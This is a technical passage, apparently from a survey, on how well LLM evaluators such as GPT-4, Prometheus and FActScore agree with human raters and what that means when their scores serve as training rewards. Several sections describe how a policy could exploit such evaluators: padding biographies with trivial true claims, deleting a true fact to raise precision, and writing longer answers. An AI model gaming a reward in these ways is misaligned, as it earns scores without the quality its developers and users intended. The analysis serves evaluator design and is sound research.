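The reference answer affected GPT-4's agreement with human raters more than the division into skills did. With a reference answer, using skill scores instead of one overall score raised the Spearman correlation from 0.641 to 0.680. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation for skill scores to 0.516, though some of that drop may have occurred because the labellers still had the reference answer.

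Agreement also varied widely by skill. The next table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the three labellers, alpha among three runs of GPT-4 on the same answers, and the Pearson correlation between GPT-4 and the labellers.

| Skill | Among labellers (alpha) | Among GPT-4 runs (alpha) | GPT-4 with labellers (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.896 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
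| Logical robustness | 0.569 | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Commonsense understanding | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.816 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.640 |
| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.784 | 0.747 |
| Insightfulness | 0.363 | 0.685 | 0.587 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.656 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.329 | 0.223 |
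| Overall | 0.488 | 0.835 | 0.732 |

A rater who is consistently stricter than the others lowers alpha but not the Pearson correlation, so the bottom row does not show that GPT-4 agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

GPT-4 agreed best with the labellers on logical correctness, where there is a right answer to compare with. The labellers hardly agreed with one another on readability, perhaps partly because most answers are readable. On the full test set, GPT-4 gave eight models average readability scores between 4.57 and 4.86, which leaves little variation to agree about. That can't be the whole explanation, because harmlessness scores were about as high and the labellers agreed on them fairly well. GPT-4 scored comprehension consistently from run to run (0.803), so it would provide a steady training reward, but the labellers often judged comprehension differently (0.296).

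The choice of evaluator also affected the results. Agreement (alpha) among GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 was 0.471 overall and lowest for logical robustness, at 0.339, although GPT-4 agreed well with people on that skill. Ye and colleagues suggest that the weaker evaluators could not reason well enough themselves to judge it. When Claude was the evaluator, Vicuna scored much closer to the proprietary models in logic and factuality, whereas the human labellers found a large gap.

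#### The verbosity test

Evaluators tend to favour long answers, and Ye and colleagues tested whether finer scoring reduces this tendency. They had GPT-3.5 make its answers to the 89 FLASK-Hard instructions wordier without changing the content. They counted how often GPT-4 gave both versions the same score, leaving out completeness and conciseness because scores for these skills should depend on length. GPT-4's scores changed most often when it gave one overall score, less often when it used the skill rubrics, and least often when it used checklists written for each instruction.

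This is encouraging for prompt-specific rubrics, but it tests only stability, on a small set of hard questions. Some of the stability may also come from the checklists' lower scores, since an answer at the bottom of the scale cannot lose further points for being wordy. The researchers did not compare the checklist scores with human scores because of the time and cost.

Across 12 models on the full test set, the correlation between a model's average answer length and its average score was 0.147 for logical correctness, 0.763 for insightfulness, 0.737 for completeness and −0.725 for conciseness. These figures suggest that a policy could raise some skill scores by writing more, but they don't prove a bias, since longer answers may really have been more complete.

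### Scores on custom criteria

Kim and colleagues compared Prometheus with people on a much smaller sample of 45 items, each with its own rubric. The items came from Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, which each have 80 chatbot prompts, and from their own Feedback Bench. They left out all coding and mathematics questions. Nine crowdworkers, in three groups of three, scored the responses. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with their scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5.

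A sample of 45 leaves considerable uncertainty, which a standard calculation can estimate. It first converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

because z has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs. For r = 0.897, z is 1.457. With 45 pairs the standard error is 1/√42, or 0.154, so the 95% interval for z runs from 1.154 to 1.759. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is about 0.82 to 0.94, assuming that the 45 pairs are independent. The same calculation gives 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.11 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5. Prometheus was clearly better than GPT-3.5 on these items, but the difference of 0.015 from GPT-4 is far too small to mean anything.

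The crowdworkers also compared the written feedback. They preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.6%. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. Harshness matters little in GRPO unless the evaluator is harsher on some kinds of answers than on others.

#### Agreement with GPT-4

Because human ratings are expensive, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4's scores in their larger tests. The table gives Pearson correlations with those scores. The last column compares them with GPT-4's scores when it graded the same responses again.

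| Test set | Prometheus 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.860 | 0.563 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.466 | 0.270 | 0.925 |
| MT Bench | 0.473 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| FLASK's 200 test prompts | 0.467 | 0.422 | 0.835 |

Unlike the other benchmarks, Feedback Bench uses responses that GPT-4 wrote to match target scores, and these targets count as the correct scores. GPT-4 wrote the responses in Prometheus's training data the same way. When GPT-4 later graded the Feedback Bench responses without access to the targets, its scores had a correlation of only 0.743 with them. Prometheus reached 0.860, probably because it had been trained on the same artificial kind of response. On ordinary responses from other models, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4 was just under 0.5.

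That is hard to square with the human comparison. If Prometheus and GPT-4 correlate with the same human scores at 0.897 and 0.882, their correlation with each other cannot be below

0.897 × 0.882 − √((1 − 0.897²)(1 − 0.882²)) = 0.58.

On Vicuna Bench and MT Bench the correlation was about 0.47. Either the 45 items were easier to score than those test sets as a whole, or the two human correlations were high partly by luck. Some of the 45 came from Feedback Bench, whose responses range from deliberately bad to deliberately good, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Luck could also be a sufficient explanation, because if the true human correlations were at the bottom of their intervals, 0.82 and 0.79, the minimum correlation would fall to about 0.30, below the observed 0.47.

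Another small evaluator did better than Prometheus on FLASK's prompts. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-Chat 13B on other FLASK data, with only the 12 skill rubrics, and it reached 0.517 on these prompts but did worse than Prometheus on the other three sets. An evaluator's agreement figure may depend heavily on how similar the test responses are to its training data.

#### Choosing the better of two responses

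The researchers also tested whether Prometheus gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. HHH Alignment, a dataset from Anthropic, has 221 pairs that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. MT Bench Human Judgments contains people's choices between chatbots' answers and allows ties, so random guessing is right only about 34% of the time. The evaluators received no reference answers in these tests.

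| Evaluator | HHH Alignment | MT Bench Human Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, before evaluator training | 73.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.7% | 57.1% |
| Prometheus 13B | 79.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88.7% | 63.9% |

Prometheus's large advantage over GPT-3.5 has almost disappeared. On HHH Alignment, the two differ by one pair out of 221. GPT-4, which was level with Prometheus on the 45 items, is now more than nine percentage points ahead. The missing reference answers may explain part of this. The criterion was also more general than the custom rubrics Prometheus was trained to apply.

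This test resembles training more closely than the 0.897 correlation does, because GRPO and DPO both depend on which of several answers to the same prompt scores higher. Prometheus beat two open reward models, which are trained specifically to predict human preferences. The stronger one scored 76.0% and 49.9% on the two sets. On this basis, Kim and colleagues suggested that Prometheus could serve as a "universal reward model", but they left the idea for future work and did not train a policy on its scores.

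### Scores by atomic fact

Min and colleagues collected more human judgments and asked a narrower question. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from very obscure to very well known and from all parts of the world. They requested a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. Freelance fact-checkers then compared every atomic fact with Wikipedia. Allowing for refusals, the biographies contained roughly 17,000 facts.

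Two annotators checked the same facts in a tenth of the data. They gave the same label to 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. If the labels in that tenth had the same mix as in the full set, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. About a fifth of the disagreements were clear mistakes, but most, like the one over Chadwick Boseman, were about debatable facts.

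According to the human labels, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's. The table shows each automatic variant's difference from these scores in percentage points, with a plus sign where the automatic score was too high. The last column shows whether the variant ranked the three systems correctly.

| Variant | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Correct ranking? |
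|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every fact supported | +57.5 | +41.7 | +28.5 | No |
| Label every fact unsupported | −42.5 | −58.3 | −71.5 | No |
| Label facts at random | +7.5 | −8.3 | −21.5 | No |
| Inst-LLAMA, no context | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | No |
| Nonparametric probability | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 | Yes |
| Inst-LLAMA with retrieval | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 | No |
| Inst-LLAMA with retrieval, plus nonparametric probability | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 | Yes |
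| ChatGPT, no context | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 | No |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 | Yes |
| ChatGPT with retrieval, plus nonparametric probability | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 | Yes |

The error rate below 2% comes from choosing the best variant for each system. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, that was Inst-LLAMA combined with nonparametric probability, but the same combination was off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI. Inst-LLAMA with retrieval was almost exactly right for PerplexityAI but 17.1 points too high for ChatGPT. No variant had an error below 2 points for all three systems, and without Wikipedia passages the error reached 39.6 points. The researchers could identify the best variant only because they had human labels for each system, so someone evaluating a new model without such labels wouldn't know which variant to use.

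Min and colleagues then used two of the better variants to score 6,500 biographies written by 12 language models and by people. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99, but both methods were automatic and might share some errors, and no human annotators checked these biographies. In a small trial on another subject, the researchers had ChatGPT summarise ten research papers on language technology and labelled the facts in the summaries by hand. The automatic score was 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from the human labels.

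#### Errors on individual facts

An evaluator can have a low error in the table even if many of its verdicts are wrong. It gets the right percentage whenever the number of false facts it accepts equals the number of true facts it rejects. Tossing a coin for each fact would give an average score of 50%, which is only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score and closer than Inst-LLAMA with retrieval came.

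Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well each variant identified individual unsupported facts. The next table gives the F1 scores, in percent, using lists of facts that people had checked.

| Variant | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every fact unsupported | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Inst-LLAMA, no context | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Nonparametric probability | 70.0 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
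| Inst-LLAMA with retrieval | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Inst-LLAMA with retrieval, plus nonparametric probability | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, no context | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval, plus nonparametric probability | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

ChatGPT with retrieval judged individual facts best for all three systems, although it never had the lowest error in the previous table. Inst-LLAMA with retrieval estimated PerplexityAI's score to within 0.1 points, but its F1 on PerplexityAI's facts was only 51.1. It must have missed about half of the unsupported facts or been wrong about half of the facts it flagged, if not both.

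F1 can also be used to estimate the share of facts an evaluator mislabels, which is (1 − F1) times the sum of the share it rejects and the share people reject. For ChatGPT's biographies, people rejected 41.7% of the facts and the Inst-LLAMA combination rejected 41.3%, so it mislabelled about 0.295 × 0.83, or 24%. ChatGPT with retrieval rejected 34.9% and mislabelled about 0.198 × 0.77, or 15%. These figures are approximate because FActScore averages over biographies and F1 over facts. Although the Inst-LLAMA combination mislabelled more facts, its overall score was off by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.8 for ChatGPT with retrieval, whose mistakes were mostly in one direction, accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support.

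### From fixed responses to rewards

All three studies compared evaluators with people on existing responses. This design can show whether an evaluator is good enough to compare a few models or find their weak points, and the better evaluators did reasonably well for those purposes. None of the models that wrote the responses had been trained to score well with these evaluators, so the studies could not show how well the scores would match human ratings after such training.

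The results also depended on the material the evaluators received. In FLASK, agreement fell most when GPT-4 wasn't given the reference answer. When Kim and colleagues trained the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Prometheus without reference answers, its correlation on Feedback Bench's new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626. On Vicuna Bench it fell from 0.457 to 0.349, about as far as it did without the rubrics (0.355). The Wikipedia passages play a similar role in FActScore. A developer who uses such an evaluator as a reward without this material can't expect the published level of agreement. If another model writes the reference answers, as GPT-4 did for many of the test prompts, training may also make the policy answer more like that model and repeat its mistakes.

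Averages are a problem for training because each response receives its own reward. Suppose an evaluator scoring the Marant biography accepts the wrong opening date of the bridge and rejects the correct year of the medal. The two mistakes cancel out, so the score is still 6/7, which is correct. If the policy then corrects the date, the evaluator accepts the new date as well, and the score stays at 6/7. If the policy keeps the wrong date and leaves out the year of the medal, the score rises to 6/6. Training would therefore favor deleting the true fact over correcting the false one.

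## Later tests of what the separate scores measure

The 2023 comparisons could not show whether the score for one quality depends on that quality alone. Researchers have since rebuilt FActScore with open models and have deliberately damaged texts to see which scores fall. Others have compared newer evaluators with experts on each criterion.

### FActScore with open models

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Inst-LLAMA, the models used in the original FActScore, with models that anyone can download. The paper tested Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, and Olmo, whose developers also publish its training data.

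To test the splitting, they compared each model's facts with the lists that people had corrected in 2023. They used BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Gemma averaged 0.867, Olmo 0.864, Llama 0.813 and Qwen 0.619. To test the checking, they had each model label the human-corrected facts. The table shows the percentage of facts that each checker accepted.

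| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

All four models ranked the three systems correctly, but they also narrowed the gaps. PerplexityAI is 29 points above InstructGPT according to people, 18.5 points according to Gemma and 9.8 according to Qwen. Errors in both directions have this effect. Let p be the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, a the share of supported facts that the checker accepts, and b the share of unsupported facts that it accepts. The score is then

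s = p·a + (1 − p)·b,

so two systems whose true scores differ by d receive scores that differ by (a − b)·d. For Gemma, a − b is roughly 18.5/29, or 0.64, if its error rates are the same for all three systems. The narrowing alone would do no harm in GRPO, which rescales the differences anyway. The wrong verdicts behind it would.

Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo for splitting and Gemma for checking, then scored biographies written by ten of the language models from the original study. Their scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with those from both original automatic versions. The ten models ranked in exactly the same order as in the version that used ChatGPT, while the version with Inst-LLAMA had ChatGPT just ahead of GPT-4. The scores were much lower, with GPT-4 at 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original versions.

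The correlation of 0.99 therefore shows only that automatic methods agree on the scores of whole models, and those scores range from 9% to 50%, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. The low scores may be partly due to how the text was split into facts. Gemma accepted 60.0% of ChatGPT's facts when people had corrected the list. When Olmo did the splitting, ChatGPT scored 46.5% on the larger set of biographies, where the original method gave it 71.6%. The two sets cover different people, so the comparison between 60.0% and 46.5% is only suggestive.

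### Splitting and padding

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several ways to break text into claims and found that the FActScore changed with the method. It judged the methods by DecompScore, which counts the claims that the original sentence supports, so a method scores well by splitting finely without adding unsupported claims. The method with by far the highest DecompScore produced a lower FActScore than most of the others, so a high FActScore can result from poor splitting. The method with the lowest DecompScore produced accurate and complete claims but often left several pieces of information in one claim. Using fewer examples in the prompt changed the FActScore by only 0.06%.

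The paper recommends trusting the score from the best splitting method and discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. That filter would remove the false statement about Michael Collins in the original FActScore prompt. It requires another check per claim.

Padding is a different problem, because the added claims can be accurate. The Marant biography had six supported facts out of seven, or 86%. Suppose the model adds that Marant was a person, that she worked in engineering and that she was alive in 1921. The score rises to 9/10, although the reader has learned nothing and the bridge's opening date is still wrong. Adding ten such statements instead of three would raise the score to 16/17, or 94%.

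*Core* (2024) found that popular methods of this kind often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. It adds a step between splitting the text into claims and checking them, which keeps only the distinct and informative claims. This step made several methods more robust to such text. The paper recommends it especially where a model can optimise against the score. In the example, it should return the biography's score to about 86%. It would not help with omissions, since the score would still measure precision.

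### Damaging one quality at a time

The most direct test of scores by skill or criterion is to make a text worse in one respect and see which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* with 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. They had GPT-4 damage each text in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or deleting a sentence. An evaluator then scored the original and the damaged version on 11 criteria, one criterion per prompt. Forty human annotators reviewed a sample and judged which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When they had detailed definitions of the criteria, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

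The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell on a five-point scale.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Invented details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 | 3.09 |
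| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A conflicting fact lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, three-quarters as much as it lowered the non-contradiction score, even though the grammar was fine. Deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by only 0.11 points, and reordering the sentences lowered the coherence score by only 0.15. Invented details came closer to the intended pattern. They lowered the non-hallucination score (not in the table) by 2.17 points and left most of the others nearly unchanged.

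The conflicting fact lowered the scores on all 11 criteria by between 2.52 and 3.68 points. If the reward is a weighted sum of these scores and the weights add up to 1, it falls by an amount in that range whatever the weights are. A developer who gave most of the weight to informativeness would still be training mainly against contradictions, and the policy could drop a sentence while losing almost no reward.

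GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus did worst at both and largely failed to tell the criteria apart, a serious weakness in a model built to grade on whatever criterion the user writes. Hu and colleagues suggest that its small size and its training data from GPT-4 may explain this. Newer evaluators may well confuse criteria less. The human annotators, like GPT-3.5, tended to overlook repetition even when the definition of fluency mentioned it.

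The researchers told the evaluator to consider only the given criterion, had it list the relevant problems before scoring, had it check its own evaluation, and showed it the definitions of the other criteria. None of these remedies produced a generally significant improvement. Even an empty criterion gave similar results, which suggests that these models are sensitive to grammar and contradiction by default when they evaluate.

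### How much the rubric's wording contributes

If evaluators fall back on a default idea of quality, a more detailed rubric should not change their scores much. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight datasets with human ratings, including FLASK's. They gave the evaluators no reference answers and used three prompts. The generic prompt asked for a quality score, the second named one criterion, and the third added a definition and a description of each score level. The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores.

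| Evaluator | Generic prompt | Name of the criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The average across the six models rose from 0.304 to 0.341 with the name of the criterion, and to 0.358 with the full rubric. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone. Of the other five models, the two from OpenAI gained the least from the full rubric, with practically no gain for GPT-4 Turbo, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained the most. Perhaps the larger models can already interpret a word like "coherence" fairly well without the rubric.

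The researchers also tested perplexity, which requires no prompt. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so it reflects how closely the text resembles the model's training data. On FLASK's data, perplexity correlated with human scores at 0.448, higher than the 0.408 for full rubrics. Rubrics helped more on other datasets. For step-by-step reasoning, the correlation rose from 0.294 with the generic prompt to 0.392 with the full rubric, and for one collection of stories it rose from 0.193 to 0.340.

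These criteria were general, such as fluency, whereas a rubric for a single prompt can contain information that the evaluator could not guess. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared the two kinds of criteria on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Evaluators from the Qwen family had to rate a physician's answer above a bad one. They were most accurate with criteria written for the specific question, less accurate with criteria shared between many questions, and least accurate with no criteria. Coarse criteria produced many ties because both answers met them. However, a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions, so they were bound to do poorly on the specific criteria.

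Reversing the scale is another way to check whether an evaluator follows the rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) changed which end of the scale stood for the better answer and found that evaluators handled the change much better on some criteria than on others. They seemed most robust on criteria that they could check against an external reference. This fits the results for FLASK and Prometheus, where the reference answer contributed a good deal to agreement with other raters.

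### Correlated scores

Researchers can also look for confusion between criteria without damaging any text, by checking how closely the scores correlate. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four evaluators compare models' answers on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Each evaluator scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93.

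An earlier analysis with a different evaluator found a similar pattern. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) collected 12,000 judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same benchmark and used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could account for the scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on one dimension, and their correlations with it (called loadings) were 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Conciseness depended mostly on a different dimension, and safety depended on none of the dimensions found.

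Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the criteria determined the overall verdict. They fitted the equation

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall score, each f is the score on a criterion, each β is a fitted weight and ε is the part that the criteria do not explain. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. In the better of the two versions, the unexplained share of the variance was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning and around 90% without. A developer can avoid this particular problem by ignoring the verdict and adding up the criterion scores. The sum will still contain little separate information about each criterion if they all measure nearly the same thing.

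Good answers are often good in several ways, so high correlations between scores do not prove that an evaluator fails to distinguish the criteria. The Arena-Hard analysis lacked the human baseline needed to interpret them, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay grading, provides one. It tested for the halo effect, the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence every separate score. The average correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the model evaluators, and from 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters on a different set of essays. The study attributes most of this correlation to real differences in ability between the writers.

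The study removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality predicted. The remaining correlation between trait scores averaged 0.26 for the evaluators, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 for one group of human raters but reached 0.26 for another. The evaluators graded Portuguese essays and the people graded English ones, on different traits. The study does not count this comparison as a finding, but it still suggests that some of the halo in evaluators is no worse than in people.

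The usual response to the halo problem is to score each criterion in a separate call. This prevents an evaluator from copying its score for one criterion to another, but it doesn't stop the evaluator from forming the same general impression each time. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a grading framework that makes separate calls by default, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them as its main method. Hu and colleagues had already used one criterion per prompt, and the scores still fell together. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring the criteria separately changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models the same. Separate calls still seem worth having when the budget allows.

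### Agreement with experts on single criteria

Many recent rubrics list narrow requirements instead of broad qualities such as completeness, and the evaluator decides whether the response meets each one. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an influential example, and physicians have checked many of its verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that its grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Since 77% of the physicians' labels were "met", a grader that always chose "met" would score about 0.44. Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians.

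Studies of yes-or-no verdicts found similar results. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looked for undesirable behaviour in models' responses. *FinTrace* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 to grade how models handle financial tasks.

| Study | Measure | Between people | Evaluator with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as reported by Borgohain and Mariathas | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
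| *BLUEX v2*, 200 verdicts | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, 90 responses | Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *FinTrace*, quality of the final answer | Chance-corrected agreement | 0.57 | 0.72 |

In BLUEX v2, the two human graders disagreed with each other on 5.5% of verdicts, while the evaluator disagreed with one on 10.5% and with the other on 13%. It most often erred by passing an answer that people had failed. The paper describes this as preferable to the opposite error in a benchmark that ranks models, but in training, each such mistake rewards an answer for something it did not do. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59.

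Evaluators agree with people much less on matters of taste. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found a correlation of 0.58 between its evaluator's ratings and the average ratings of three people for generated images, but only 0.16 for invented acronyms. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of 24 explanations of software failures, evaluators matched people in 74–88% of cases on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful remedy, but in only 58% on brevity. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise found that evaluators came close to human agreement on an objective rubric but not on subjective ones.

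#### What the human figure means

An evaluator can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, although BLUEX v2 and *Rating the Pitch* both describe agreement between people as the practical ceiling. Suppose each person's score is the true quality plus a random error, and the two have equal variance. The scores of two people then have a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator that always gave the true quality would have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with one person's scores, and 1/√(1 + 1/3), or 0.87, with the average of three people's scores. An evaluator that only matches the human figure of 0.5 is therefore far from perfect, and exceeding that figure is not necessarily remarkable. This may explain part of the FinTrace result, because that study compared its evaluator with the consensus of the annotators.

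*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, also found that its evaluator, DeepSeek v4-Pro, correlated better with people than they did with one another. The evaluator overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and the paper gives the resulting wider spread of scores as another reason for the high correlation.

Part of the agreement may also be unrelated to the quality being scored. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that methods that did not measure that quality could still reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public test sets, so an agreement of 75% or 80% is less impressive than it looks. Perturbation tests such as those of Hu and colleagues don't have this weakness, because the researchers know exactly what changed.

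#### Simpler labels and clearer criteria

Giving the evaluator fewer labels can improve agreement. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write research reports and at first let its evaluator choose between "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), agreement was lower for "partially satisfied" than for the other labels, both among strong evaluators and between evaluators and human experts. The report gives no figures. HealthBench's physicians similarly agreed on clearly good or bad responses but disagreed about those in between.

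StepFun therefore reduced the labels to two. Partly meeting a positive requirement counts as failing it, and partly showing a fault counts as showing it fully. This removes the least reliable label, but a report that partly meets every positive requirement now gets the same score as one that meets none, so the reward can't train the policy to progress from meeting none to partly meeting them all.

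Using fewer labels also raises agreement without improving the evaluator, since there are fewer ways to disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. For naturalness, one of the four, a kappa that gives credit for near misses was 0.72, higher than the ordinary kappa of 0.64 for factual accuracy. The two kappas are not directly comparable, and the researchers warn against concluding that one type of label is generally more reliable. The evaluator also judged length poorly, identifying only 14% of the answers labelled as too long.

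Five graded examples slightly raised the same evaluator's accuracy on 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, from 78.0% to 80.7%. With the examples, 54 wrong verdicts became correct and 32 correct ones became wrong. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task had already reached 86.8%.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) divided rubrics into sub-criteria and had a model rewrite those on which several evaluators disagreed most. The evaluators then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (difference in Kendall's tau −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a dataset of dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's pre-registered criteria. The procedure used no human labels, so the evaluators may have converged on an interpretation of the rubric that experts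 did not share.

The HealthBench data suggest that rewriting criteria could have only a limited effect on disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, who were not unanimous in 22.5% of cases. The criterion being judged explained only 4–7% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to the individual case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguous as when the question involved no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts might therefore help as well as clearer rubrics, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

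## Why agreement on fixed responses need not survive training

Almost all the agreement figures so far come from answers by models that were not trained to score well with the evaluator. Simple probability shows when such a figure is still a good guide to agreement after training.

### When weak agreement only slows progress

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest case, because the policy stays the same and the evaluator only picks among its answers. For a single prompt, let Q be the quality of an answer and S its score, both in standard deviations above or below the policy's average answer. If Q and S are jointly normal (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r, an answer with score s has an expected quality of r × s. The highest of N scores is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on N. The chosen answer therefore has

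expected quality = r × m.

A perfect evaluator has r = 1 and gains the full m, which is about 1.77 for 16 answers.

| Number of answers | r = 1 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a developer needs about 32 answers to gain as much as they would from four with a perfect evaluator. That is about eight times as many, but drawing more answers always helps as long as the correlation is above zero.

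Training follows the same rule if all it does is make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λS) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average score then rises by λ and the average quality by rλ. The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers, where π₀ is the policy before training. Here it equals λ²/2, so

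quality gain = r × √(2 × KL).

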